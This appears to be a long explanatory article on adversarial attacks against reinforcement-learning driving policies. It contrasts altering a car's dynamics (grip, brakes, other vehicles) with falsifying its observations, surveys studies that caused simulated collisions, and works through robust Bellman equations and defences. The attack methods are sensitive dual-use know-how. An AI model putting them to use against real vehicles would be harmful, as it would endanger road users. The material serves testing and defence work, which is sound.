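# Attacking autonomous driving agents by changing the environment's dynamics

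## Policies, transition functions and attackers: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward over time. In driving, the result is a policy, a rule that maps what the car observes to a steering, throttle or brake command. The policy is usually a neural network. Developers usually train it in simulation, so it fits the way the simulated car and traffic respond. If that response changes, a car with perfectly accurate sensors can still leave the road. In a dynamics attack, an attacker deliberately changes how the world responds to the car's actions, without tampering with the policy or its sensor readings. In the better-known observation attack, the attacker falsifies what the policy receives, while the road and the car behave as before.

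### A driving agent as a decision process

Take one car on one road. The car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) along a two-lane country road, some way behind a lorry, towards a flat left-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres. Its destination lies beyond the bend. Researchers model such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of repeated decisions under incomplete information. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, build it from these components:

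- S is the set of states. A state s holds the true situation at one instant, such as the position, speed and heading of the car and of the lorry.
- A is the set of actions a open to the car, such as steering, accelerating and braking.
- T is the transition function, also called the dynamics. T(s'|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s' if the car takes action a in state s.
- R is the reward function. It attaches a number to each transition, positive for arriving and negative for hitting the lorry or leaving the road.
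- X is the set of possible observations, and O(x|s) is the probability of observation x in state s. Observations differ from states because sensors are noisy and the lorry hides part of the road.

The policy, written π(a|x), gives the probability of each action for a given observation. At each step the sensors deliver an observation x, the policy outputs an action a, the transition function determines the next state s', and the reward for that transition is added to a total. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted total.

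For example, *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving simulator and training method from the company Applied Intuition. The policy receives the car's own speed, size, steering angle and acceleration, the relative position of its goal, up to 20 other road users within 50 metres and up to 200 nearby road segments. It outputs a jerk (a rate of change of acceleration) ten times a second. The car earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses between 0 and 3 points for leaving the drivable area. The simulator draws the size of this penalty separately for each car at the start of each episode. With a γ of 0.99, a reward ten seconds away (100 steps) counts for about 37% of an immediate one, so a possible crash on the bend already affects the decision to brake on the straight.

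The expected discounted total from state s onwards is the value of that state. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation, written here as if the policy received the state directly:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γ V^π(s')]

This formula depends on T, so an attacker who changes T can lower the value of a state without changing π or R. The methods for finding the worst dynamics start from this fact.

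"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Everything else that influences the next state has to go into T, though the modeller has some freedom to choose what goes in the state and what goes in T. The lorry's position belongs in the state, while the rule by which its driver brakes belongs in T. The grip of the road could go in either. This choice matters less to the policy than whether it receives the quantity as an observation. In TerraZero the policy receives four numbers that describe how strongly the car responds to commands, and it can adapt to them, whereas an ordinary car cannot directly measure the grip on the next bend.

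*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the distribution of initial states as a component of the decision process, separate from T. Placing the lorry 30 metres ahead at the start, instead of 60, changes that distribution but not T, while making the lorry brake harder changes T.

### What the transition function contains for a car

Tyre grip is the easiest part to quantify. A car whose tyres have grip coefficient μ can take a flat bend of radius r without sliding at speeds up to √(μgr), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 m/s on a bend of radius 100 metres, the car needs a coefficient of about 0.41. The coefficient is roughly 0.9 on dry asphalt and roughly 0.3 on packed snow. The same steering command from the same state therefore keeps the car in its lane on dry asphalt but sends it sliding towards the outer edge on packed snow.

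Mass cancels out of that formula, but a heavy load reduces acceleration for the same engine force and, if it sits high, makes the car tip over sooner. Actuator response is the link between a command and the movement that follows. At 20 m/s, brakes that act 0.2 seconds late let the car travel another 4 metres before it starts to slow. Schott and colleagues give the example of a policy that commands a steering angle α while the wheels turn to α + ε. They count this as altered dynamics because the command no longer has its usual effect on the car. Road shape affects the dynamics through the bend's radius, slope and banking. If the bend tightens to 80 metres, the required grip rises from 0.41 to 0.51.

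The behaviour of other road users is also part of T. The next state includes the lorry's next position, so the lorry driver's habits affect which next states are likely. In the TerraZero simulator, some of the surrounding vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver speeds up and slows down behind the vehicle in front. The model has default, assertive and cautious settings, and a vehicle may switch between them during an episode. Schott and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes while somebody alters the speed of the vehicles around it. The car ends up in a traffic situation that its action would not normally have produced, even though its own tyres, brakes and steering work as usual.

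### Three things called a transition model

Researchers use "transition model", "dynamics" and "environment model" to mean any of three things: the physics of the real world, the rules of a simulator, or a learned world model. The three are easy to confuse, and it is important to distinguish them.

Nobody has a formula for the real world's transition function, which depends on rubber, asphalt, brake fluid and other drivers. Engineers can only measure its outputs.

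A simulator's transition function is program code that users can often edit. CARLA, an open driving simulator, lets users change the physical properties of a vehicle and its wheels while a simulation runs (CARLA's *Control and monitor vehicle physics* page). The adjustable properties include tyre friction, mass, drag coefficient, centre of mass, and the curves for steering and engine torque (CARLA's *release 0.9.4* note, 2019), so a dynamics attack in a simulator can consist of changing one number.

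However, a simulator contains only the physics that its programmers put there. In CARLA, changes in the weather affect only what the cameras capture, not the physics, according to its *1st. World and client* guide. The rain setting affects only the colour camera, according to the documentation of Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes to a simulator. Turning the rain up to its maximum therefore changes the car's observations but not the dynamics, even if the car then misses a bend. To make the road slippery, the tester has to lower the tyre friction separately. TerraZero's cars follow a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one. Only its trucks have tyre cornering forces, so the car model has no grip coefficient for an adversary to lower. The nearest substitutes are the four response numbers, each between 0.5 and 1.5, which scale the throttle and steering response and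 the limits on acceleration and speed. Numerical settings can also alter the dynamics. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* page shows simulated velocity and acceleration deviating once the physics time step exceeds 0.01 seconds.

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene develops. Developers train it on recorded data, then use it in place of a simulator or let the car plan with it. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) call reinforcement learning "model-based" if the agent builds a model of its environment and bases its decisions on the model's predictions, and "model-free" otherwise. They warn that such a model can diverge from the real environment, which they consider particularly relevant to driving because traffic may be too complex to model explicitly. Most of the work they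 survey is model-free.

An attack on the simulator, the world model or the real road is not automatically an attack on the others. Lowering the friction in a simulator does not change the real asphalt. If somebody corrupts the world model a car plans with, the car may enter a bend at 35 m/s even though its tyres respond as they always did. If somebody puts oil on the real bend, the simulator and the world model still predict a dry one. An effect can pass from one to another only by some route, and anyone who reports such an attack has to show that route. The most important route is training, since a policy fitted to a simulator's rules keeps that fit on the road. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), for instance, describes policies trained purely in simulation on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with the aim of driving there in real traffic. For robots in general, Schott and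 colleagues name friction, mass, actuator response and the modelling of contact between surfaces as places where simulated and real dynamics differ.

### When the attacker acts and what the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur. In a training-time attack, the adversary interferes while the policy is still being trained. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) lists ways to replace the true transition function with a false one at this stage. The attacker can change a parameter that controls the training environment, substitute a fake transition function of the same form, or alter the learner's observations of the state. The learner then finds a policy that is good under the false transition function. If the real bend is covered in snow, with a grip of 0.3, but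 an attacker has fixed the simulator's grip at 0.9, training may well produce a policy that enters the bend at 20 m/s. Altering the learner's observations can have the same result, although it is by definition an observation attack.

In a test-time attack, the policy is already trained and stays fixed while the adversary changes its surroundings. NIST describes evasion, the main attack at this stage, as modifying the samples that a model receives. That description fits an altered camera image much better than a slippery road. Demontis and colleagues also include attackers who manipulate the environment directly, by adding objects or by sending in other agents with a malicious policy. The adversary may act once or continually. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes disturbances that an adversary chooses online, in response to the current state, from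 environment parameters that typically stay fixed for a whole episode. A gust of wind timed to hit the car in mid-bend is an example of the first, and a bend that is icy throughout is an example of the second.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the policy. A white-box attacker knows its architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only query it or watch how the car responds. NIST calls the cases in between grey-box, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without full access can train a substitute policy, develop an attack on it and try that attack on the real policy, since attacks often transfer between similar policies.

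These labels describe the adversary's knowledge of the policy, but a dynamics attack also requires information about the transition function. From the policy's weights, the adversary can learn how the car's steering command depends on its observations, but not how the next state depends on friction. For that, the adversary needs the transition function, an approximation of it, or many trials.

### What the attacker wants and how much the attacker may change

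An untargeted attack aims to make the policy do badly in any way. Schott and colleagues write this as finding the adversary that minimises the policy's expected total reward. In a targeted attack, the adversary seeks one chosen outcome and maximises a separate reward designed for it. In the bend example, an untargeted attacker would succeed if the car braked to a standstill on the straight and never reached its destination, while a targeted attacker might want the car to cross the outer edge at a particular marker post. Total reward may fall because of discomfort, delay or a crash, so a large fall does not by itself show that the car became dangerous. Similarly, a crash in an untargeted attack does not show that the adversary could have chosen where it happened.

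The perturbation budget limits how far the adversary may change the attacked quantity. For images, the budget is usually a distance, so the altered image x' must satisfy ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε for some small ε. Dynamics have no common scale, because friction, mass and a lorry's braking behaviour are measured in different units. Their budget is more often a range for each quantity, such as a grip coefficient between 0.5 and 0.9, or a maximum sideways force. The uncertainty set consists of all the transition functions that the budget permits, and the adversary picks from this set.

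An attacker's budget can be too large. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out that overly aggressive attacks can make the task unsolvable. With a grip of 0.05, about that of wet ice, a car needs roughly 400 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the ice begins 50 metres before the bend, every policy leaves the road, so testers learn nothing about a particular policy from its failure.

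### Stress-testing and hostile attack

A developer looking for the grip value at which the car leaves the bend solves the same minimisation problem as a saboteur. In a stress test, the developer owns both the policy and the simulator, so they have white-box access and can rerun the bend thousands of times. Any plausible failure is useful, including one that nobody would cause on purpose. NIST similarly justifies studying white-box attacks, despite their very strong assumptions, as a way to test a system against worst-case adversaries. Schott and colleagues add that even black-box methods improve robustness mainly by preparing a policy for varied and uncertain conditions, and less by imitating a realistic adversary.

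A hostile attacker has to make the change in the physical world, with oil, tampered brakes or another car, on a road where other people may notice. A stress test that finds a failure at a grip of 0.35 is good evidence that the policy is fragile there, but it does not show whether anybody could produce that grip at the right place and time. Some of these failures can also happen without an attacker. NIST's taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so it does not cover a car that slides off the bend on January snow, even if a developer found the same weakness with an adversarial search.

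## How changing the dynamics differs from falsifying observations

An observation attack interferes with the policy's choice of action, while a dynamics attack interferes with how the world responds to that action. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized the observation attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which much later work uses. An adversary ν replaces the true state s with a false state ν(s) before the policy receives it. The policy then draws its action from π(a|ν(s)) instead of π(a|s), but the world still moves on from the true state s according to the transition function T. In their example, a car plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. The perturbation budget is a set B(s) of false states that the adversary may substitute for s, such as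 all positions within the sensor's usual error.

If the policy normally receives the full state, the probability of moving from s to s' under each attack is:

Observation attack: P(s'|s) = Σ_a π(a|ν(s)) T(s'|s,a)

Dynamics attack: P(s'|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) T'(s'|s,a)

Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction. For changes in physical parameters such as mass or length, they point to a different framework, the robust Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the true state and the transition probabilities are the worst case from a given set.

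### What each attack can make happen next

Because the terms π(a|ν(s)) are probabilities, the next-state distribution under an observation attack is a weighted average of the distributions T(s'|s,a) that the car's own actions allow in state s. The attacker can change the weights but not the distributions. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) describe falsifying a fixed policy's observations as equivalent to replacing that policy with another in an unchanged world. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the attacked agent in the same way.

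Suppose the lorry ahead of the car has a 0.001 probability of braking hard within the next tenth of a second, whatever the car does in that instant. Every distribution in the mixture then gives hard braking that probability, so the mixture does too. An attacker who falsifies the camera image can make the car accelerate towards the lorry, but cannot make the lorry more likely to brake at that moment. An attacker who changes the dynamics can raise the probability to 1. Similarly, no steering command can move a car half a metre sideways in a tenth of a second, so an observation attack cannot do so either, but a shove from another vehicle can. Over several seconds, an observation attacker may still influence the lorry indirectly, for example if its driver reacts to a car following too closely. Even then, the distribution of outcomes at each step is a mixture of those the car's actions can produce.

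In practice, observation attackers cannot reach every mixture. They can only bring about actions that the policy would choose for some false state in B(s). If the policy brakes fully for every state in that set, the attacker cannot make it do anything else. (Sun and colleagues also count altered commands as a changed policy, and not as changed dynamics as Schott and colleagues do.)

Some dynamics attacks produce nothing outside the mixtures. Full braking decelerates a car at about 7.8 m/s² with a grip of 0.8, and at about 5.9 m/s² with a grip of 0.6. But a car on the better surface also decelerates at 5.9 m/s² if its policy brakes less hard. An observation attacker who could cause that gentler braking would produce the same positions and speeds as a dynamics attacker who made the road slippery. An investigator would need a record of the car's commands, as well as its path, to tell the two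 attacks apart.

### Copying an observation attack by changing the dynamics

A dynamics attacker can copy any observation attack under three conditions. The policy has to be fixed and memoryless, so that its action depends only on the present observation. Rewards have to depend only on the states and not on the commands. Finally, the attacker must be free to choose any transition function. Given an observation attack ν, the attacker then sets, for every action a:

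T'(s'|s,a) = Σ_b π(b|ν(s)) T(s'|s,b)

The right-hand side does not contain a, so the car's actual command has no effect. Whatever the policy outputs, the world responds as if the policy had received the false state and chosen an action b on that basis. Inserting this T' into the formula for a dynamics attack gives

Σ_a π(a|s) T'(s'|s,a) = Σ_b π(b|ν(s)) T(s'|s,b)

because the probabilities π(a|s) add up to 1. Both attacks therefore lead from each state to the same next states with the same probabilities. If both start from the same state, they also give the same distribution over whole journeys, and so the same expected total reward. The last step needs the condition on rewards. If the car loses points for harsh braking commands, the totals can differ even on identical paths, because the policy issues different commands in the two cases.

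An attacker who changes the dynamics can rarely reproduce the effect of a false observation within a perturbation budget. A small error in a distance reading may be enough to make a policy coast instead of braking fully. To reproduce this, the dynamics attacker has to make full braking slow the car no more than coasting does, which requires a grip close to zero. A budget that keeps the grip between 0.5 and 0.9 rules this out. The road would also have to turn slippery in exactly the states where the false reading matters, but many dynamics budgets allow only one grip value for the whole episode. Matching a small change in observations can therefore require a very large change in the dynamics.

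The copy also fails if the policy can adapt. If a sensor always reports obstacles 10 metres too far away, a policy retrained with that sensor should learn to brake 10 metres earlier. Retraining cannot help in the copied dynamics, because commands have no effect there. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, an adversary swaps the observations so that the normally optimal policy earns nothing. A policy that acts at random is unaffected because its actions don't depend on the observations. If rewards in that example depended only on states, the random policy would also earn nothing under the copied dynamics.

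The two attacks stop being equivalent when the policy uses past observations, even without retraining. Falsifying observations gives the policy a history of false states, while changing the dynamics gives it a history of true ones, so it may choose different actions from the same true state.

### A braking car with less grip or a wrong distance

A car travelling at speed v on a level road with grip coefficient μ needs at least v²/(2μg) to stop. Suppose a policy drives at 20 m/s and brakes fully once its distance sensor reports a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. The table ignores any delay in the brakes.

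| Case | True distance when braking starts | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, grip 0.8 | 30 m | 25.5 m | Stops 4.5 m short |
| Grip lowered to 0.72 | 30 m | 28.3 m | Stops 1.7 m short |
| Grip lowered to 0.6 | 30 m | 34.0 m | Hits the obstacle at 6.8 m/s |
| Sensor reads 10 m too far, grip 0.8 | 20 m | 25.5 m | Hits the obstacle at 9.3 m/s |

Lowering the grip by 10% uses up more than half of the safety margin without causing a crash. The car starts to crash when the grip falls to about 0.68, 15% below the original value. With the grip at 0.6, the policy receives the correct distance and brakes fully at the usual moment, but the car does not slow down fast enough. With the faulty sensor, the brakes and tyres work normally, but the policy starts to brake half a second too late.

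The two attacks also call for different checks. A constant error of 10 metres is hard to find by comparing the distance sensor with the speedometer, because at 20 m/s the reported distance still shrinks by the correct 2 metres every tenth of a second. A second, independent distance sensor would expose the error. If the attacker introduces the error while the car is approaching, the reported distance jumps by 10 metres between two readings, which the car's movement cannot explain.

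Two distance sensors will still agree on a slippery road, but the car's response will not match the braking command. After half a second of full braking, the car should be travelling at 16.1 m/s, but with a grip of 0.6 it is still travelling at 17.1 m/s and has covered 9.3 of its 30 metres. Gentle braking beforehand would have revealed little, because a surface with a grip of 0.6 can easily supply the 2 m/s² required. Comparing the command with the response exposes the low grip only when the car needs more grip than the road can provide.

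A mismatch between command and response does not prove that the dynamics have changed, since an attacker could also have falsified the speed reading. The car needs an independent measurement of its speed to tell which happened. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) showed that statistical tests on what an agent observes can detect existing attacks that falsify observations, although an attacker can construct others that escape such tests.

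### Effects that last after the attack has stopped

Schott and colleagues point out that the two attacks affect later steps differently. Falsifying an observation at one step changes the rest of the journey only if it changes the policy's decision at that step, whereas altering the dynamics puts the car in a different state, from which the journey continues.

Suppose the car brakes on ice with a grip of 0.1 for the first half second, then on asphalt with a grip of 0.8. The policy commands full braking throughout, as it would on a dry road. The car leaves the ice at 19.5 m/s after 9.9 metres and needs another 24.2 metres to stop, 34.1 metres in total, so it hits the obstacle. Now suppose the road is dry and the attacker falsifies the distance reading during the same half second. If the policy still brakes fully, the car stops after 25.5 metres, the same distance as without an attack.

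This difference has exceptions. A policy with memory can store a false observation and act on it later, even if its immediate decision stayed the same. A policy can also undo some changes to the state. If the car is pushed sideways, the policy can often steer it back into its lane within a few seconds. The push may have no lasting effect on a long empty road, but there may be no time to correct it if it happens just before an obstacle.

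Researchers can sensibly measure an observation attack by how much it changes the policy's actions, but a dynamics attack can end in a crash without changing those actions at all, so they should measure it differently.

### Painted patterns and attackers who learn the dynamics

Some attackers alter the physical world only to change what the car perceives. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes several earlier examples. Yang and colleagues optimised patterns painted on the road, and Kong and colleagues did the same with advertising signs. The "hijacking" attack of Boloor and colleagues makes the car follow a sequence of actions that the attacker specified in advance.

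They tested their own attack in CarRacing, a simple driving game that shows the track from above. They placed a rectangle of 25 by 30 pixels at a fixed position on the ground and chose a target image, such as the car standing off the track. They then searched for the grey-scale pattern on the rectangle that would bring the scene closest to that image within 25 time steps. The car reached the chosen place in all three tests, on a straight section, a left bend and a right bend, although it did not always point in the intended direction. Random patterns of the same size had little effect.

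This is a targeted attack with an object fixed in the world, but it does not change the dynamics. The program draws the pattern into the image the policy receives, and the car then moves under the game's usual rules. The effect weakened when the object was partly out of the car's view, whereas ice would have had the same effect whether or not it was in view.

A practical way to classify such cases is to record the car's steering and braking commands in a run without the attack, then replay them in the altered world with the same random numbers for traffic. If the car follows the same path, the alteration works only through perception; otherwise, it has changed the transition function. An attacker can also change both at once. For example, an oil patch may reduce grip and also look like a shadow to the camera, in which case the replay measures only the effect of the reduced grip.

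Buddareddygari and colleagues needed a model of the dynamics to design their pattern, because the pattern's appearance changes as the car moves, and the car's movement depends on how the policy reacts to the pattern. They therefore recorded many drives with random noise added to the actions, and trained a neural network to predict the next image from the current image and action. They could then use this network to calculate how a small change to the pattern would affect the car's position many steps later. They also assumed full knowledge of the policy. They used the learned model to plan the attack, which does not change the transition function that moves the car.

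*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang et al., 2026) uses a learned dynamics model in a similar way but without access to the policy. The attacker uses 20 recorded episodes of safe driving and access to a similar environment to train three networks: one that scores how unsafe a situation looks, a substitute policy, and one that predicts the next observation. At every step, the attacker searches for a small change to the observation that makes the substitute policy's action lead to the worst predicted score, then passes the altered observation to the real policy. The physical state still follows the original transition function.

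In the driving simulator MetaDrive, this raised the mean safety cost per episode from 0.01 to 11.93. The cost counts only time steps in which the car exceeds 10 km/h, not collisions or departures from the road, so the attack caused an average of about 12 steps of speeding in an episode of up to 1,001 steps. The mean reward fell slightly, from 256.5 to 246.7, so a developer who monitored only the reward could easily have missed the attack.

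The same study tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs and in none of the 20 runs without an attack. The attacker changed the compressed representation of the camera image inside the robot's software, along with the measured speed and turning rate. The result therefore applies to an attacker with access to that software, not to someone who holds a misleading picture in front of the camera.

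### Recent observation attacks in simulated traffic

Three further studies, from overlapping groups at Beijing Jiaotong University, produced collisions in the traffic simulator SUMO. The policy receives a list of numbers giving the car's speed and heading, and the distance, direction and motion of the six nearest vehicles. It outputs an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². A second network, the adversary, outputs a target acceleration for the car. An algorithm with access to the policy's weights then searches for the change to the observation that brings the policy's output closest to this target, without changing any number by more than ε.

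In the equations of *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025), the adversary adds a perturbation only to the policy's input, and the simulator carries out the resulting action as usual. This is an attack on observations, although the study describes the perturbation as "injected into the environment", which suggests a dynamics attack. The adversary was limited to four altered steps in an episode of at most 30. With an ε of 0.05, it raised the collision rate of a policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, from 2% to 64% in a left turn across traffic and from 0% to 83% when merging onto a main road. The method first trains the adversary to imitate successful earlier attacks, but in the merging task an adversary trained without such examples also reached 83%.

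Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, placed no limit on the number of altered steps. In the left-turn task, an ε of 0.05 reduced the success rate of the PPO policy from 100% to 1%, and that of a policy trained with SAC, another common algorithm, from 100% to 6.5%. A policy they trained against the adversary still succeeded in 87% of episodes. The attack was much weaker with an ε of 0.01, when the SAC policy succeeded 99% of the time and the PPO policy 41%.

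*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) let the adversary alter at most five steps. With an ε of 0.03, the attack reduced the PPO policy's success rate in the left turn from 100% to 17.8%, while the paper's defended policy succeeded 96.3% of the time. With an ε of 0.07, the defended policy's success rate fell to 61.3%.

The formal definitions in these last two studies could mislead a reader about what the adversary changes. Both make the adversary's action an input to the transition function, which is how one would model an adversary who pushes the car or steers another vehicle. In the experiments, however, the action only sets the goal of the search for a false observation. All three studies therefore provide strong evidence that small errors in a policy's input can cause collisions in simulation, but no evidence about how the same policies respond to worse brakes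 or a slippery road.

### Which defences carry over

One family of defences makes the policy less sensitive to small changes in its input. Zhang and colleagues justify it with a bound. If an attacker may replace s with any state ŝ in B(s), the loss in value at any state is at most

α · max_s max_ŝ D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max|R|

D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training whenever the policy acts differently in neighbouring states. The bound is a weak numerical guarantee because, with a γ of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, whereas the loss can never exceed 200 times that reward. The bound is informative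 only if D_TV stays below about 0.01.

The penalty can work well against observation attacks. Fan and colleagues tested it on simulated vehicles in the study that included the small robot. In a task where a car drives in a circle, the best variant reduced the mean cost under their attack from 96.8 to 0.8. However, it also reduced the reward without any attack in a drone task, from 1,137 to 553.

None of this protects against a change in the dynamics, because the bound assumes that T is fixed. In an extreme case, a policy that ignores its sensors and always brakes fully has a D_TV of zero, so no observation attack can harm it. With a grip of 0.6, it still needs 34 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Randomised smoothing has the same limitation, because it steadies the choice of action without changing the action's effect. Schott and colleagues describe this method as combining the policy's outputs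 over many noisy copies of an observation.

Detectors that discard suspicious observations could even do harm. When the road becomes slippery, the unusual observations are correct and are the only sign that the car is responding differently. A safety shield, which blocks actions it predicts are dangerous, is only as reliable as its predictions. If the shield assumes a grip of 0.8, it will let the car approach the obstacle at 20 m/s until 30 metres remain.

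Adversarial training can be used against both kinds of attack, but a policy trained against false observations may not withstand changed dynamics. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), a follow-up to the work of Zhang and colleagues, alternates between training the policy and training an adversary that falsifies its observations. A developer can use the same procedure with an adversary that changes friction. Without such an adversary, training on false observations alone gives the policy no incentive to learn how to drive on ice.

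Recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, are more promising. Schott and colleagues note that this memory limits the effect of a single false observation and can also help detect changed dynamics. They also describe domain randomisation, in which developers randomly vary quantities such as friction, mass and sensor noise during training, so that one procedure covers changes to both dynamics and observations. It prepares a policy for the range of values the developer chose, but not specifically for the worst combination within that range.

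Slower driving helps in both cases. At 15 m/s, the car in the braking example would stop in 19.1 metres on the slippery road, where grip is 0.6 and it has 30 metres available. With the faulty sensor and a grip of 0.8, it would stop in 14.3 metres and have 20 available. Slower driving may account for some of the gains from training against observation attacks. Without an attack, the defended policy of Wei and colleagues averaged 10.98 m/s, while the PPO policy averaged 12.97 m/s. Since stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the slower car could lose about 28% of its grip and still stop within the distance the faster car needs on a normal road. Wei and colleagues did not test this. They varied traffic density, which is part of the dynamics, but they chose the values themselves and did not let an adversary search for one that would make the car fail.

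## Calculating the worst dynamics for a fixed policy

If the set of permitted transition functions is known, a tester can use a variant of the Bellman equation to calculate which one is worst for a fixed policy.

The framework for this is the robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single T with an uncertainty set U. Its standard form comes from *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002; journal version 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). Both papers were concerned with statistical error in transition probabilities estimated from data, because a policy that is optimal for the estimate may do badly under the true probabilities. *Robust dynamic programming* nevertheless describes the problem as a contest in which an adversary observes the policy and then picks the transition probabilities that minimise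 the policy's reward.

Iyengar tested the idea on randomly generated stopping problems, in which a decision-maker chooses at each step whether to continue or to stop and collect a reward. The adversary could choose any transition probabilities within a 95% confidence region around the estimate. Policies designed for the worst case achieved more than 2.5 times the worst-case value of ordinary policies, but about 15% less value than ordinary policies when the estimate was correct. An ordinary policy can therefore be fragile even when the adversary stays within plausible estimation error.

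### The robust Bellman equation

For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value of each state satisfies

V(s) = min_{T∈U} Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γ V(s')]

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimum in front. It gives the true worst case only if U is rectangular, a condition explained below.

In a two-state example, a car earns 1 point for every step in its lane. At each step it leaves the lane with probability q, and from then on it earns nothing. With a γ of 0.99, the value of being in the lane satisfies V = 1 + 0.99(1 − q)V, so V = 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − q)). If q is 1%, the value is 50.3. If the adversary may choose any q from 1% to 2%, it minimizes the value by choosing 2%, which gives 33.6.

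With more states, a tester solves the equation by repeatedly inserting the latest estimate into the right-hand side. In the lane example, 50.3 gives 49.8, 49.8 gives 49.3, and the results approach 33.6. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so when γ is 0.99, 459 rounds are enough to reduce the error to 1% of its initial size.

Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the method works because the adversary faces an ordinary decision process. The adversary's states are the same as the car's, its action in each state is a choice of next-state probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the car's. The car's policy is fixed, so it is part of the adversary's environment.

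Finding the best robust policy is harder. The developer then has to solve

V(s) = max_π min_{T∈U} Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γ V(s')]

Any change to π can change which T is worst, so π and T have to be worked out together. Grand-Clément shows that the best policy may need to remember what has happened so far if U does not contain all mixtures of its members, whereas evaluating a fixed policy does not require U to contain them. An attacker facing a finished policy needs only the easier equation, while robust training algorithms start from the harder one.

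### Rectangularity and shared friction

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities at each state without restricting the choice at any other state. In the stricter version that Iyengar uses, the choices for different actions in the same state are also independent. The name comes from geometry, since any permitted x in a rectangle can go with any permitted y.

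This independence makes the calculation tractable. The adversary can solve a small problem at each state, and the combined solutions always lie in U. The small problems are often easy. If the budget sets a limit of ε on the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes in all the next-state probabilities, the adversary moves a probability of ε/2 from the best next states to the worst one. Iyengar compared run times on random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, using another simple family of sets. Finding the best robust policy took about as many rounds as finding an ordinary optimal policy, and a little less than twice the time.

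Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Grand-Clément gives a proof in which the states are towns and the policy has only one action. The policy earns a reward only in the starting town, so the adversary tries to keep the traveller away from it for as long as possible. The probabilities of arriving at each town must add up to 1, just like those of leaving it, and this constraint links the towns. The worst dynamics then follow a tour that visits every town once before returning, if the road network allows one. A fast way to calculate the worst dynamics would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

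Friction on a real road links states in a similar way. A wet road with a grip of 0.6 has roughly that grip for every car position, speed and heading. A rectangular set that allows 0.5 to 0.9 in each state lets the adversary give the same metre of asphalt a grip of 0.9 for a car at 20 m/s and 0.5 for a car at 19 m/s. In Iyengar's version, the asphalt could also have one grip for braking and another for steering. Some independence between places is reasonable for grip, which varies along a real road where there are patches of ice, but the car's mass is the same throughout a journey.

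The extra freedom can produce failures that no real road would cause. For example, suppose a tall van has to brake for a queue and later take a sharp bend. On a slippery road, it has a 10% chance of hitting the queue, but in the bend it only slides onto a flat verge. On a road with good grip, it always stops in time, but has a 10% chance of tipping over in the bend. With one grip value for the whole road, the chance of a crash is 10% either way. A rectangular adversary can make the road slippery at the queue and give it good grip in the bend, which raises the chance to 19%.

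A rectangular set that contains all the realistic transition functions still gives a valid lower bound on the policy's value, so a policy that does well against the whole set also does well on every realistic road. A failure is harder to interpret because it may depend on a combination of dynamics across states that no real road has. A tester can check this by looking at what the adversary chooses in each state. If it chooses the lowest grip everywhere, the worst transition function describes a uniformly slippery road, which belongs to the realistic set, and the calculated value is exact.

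### Uncertainty sets with shared parameters

If grip is the only uncertain quantity, a tester can avoid rectangular sets by evaluating the policy at grips of 0.50, 0.51 and so on up to 0.90, which takes 41 ordinary calculations. Testing only the two extremes is not enough, because with shared parameters the worst case can lie in the middle of the range. The number of combinations grows quickly with more uncertain quantities, and ten quantities with 41 values each give more than 10^16.

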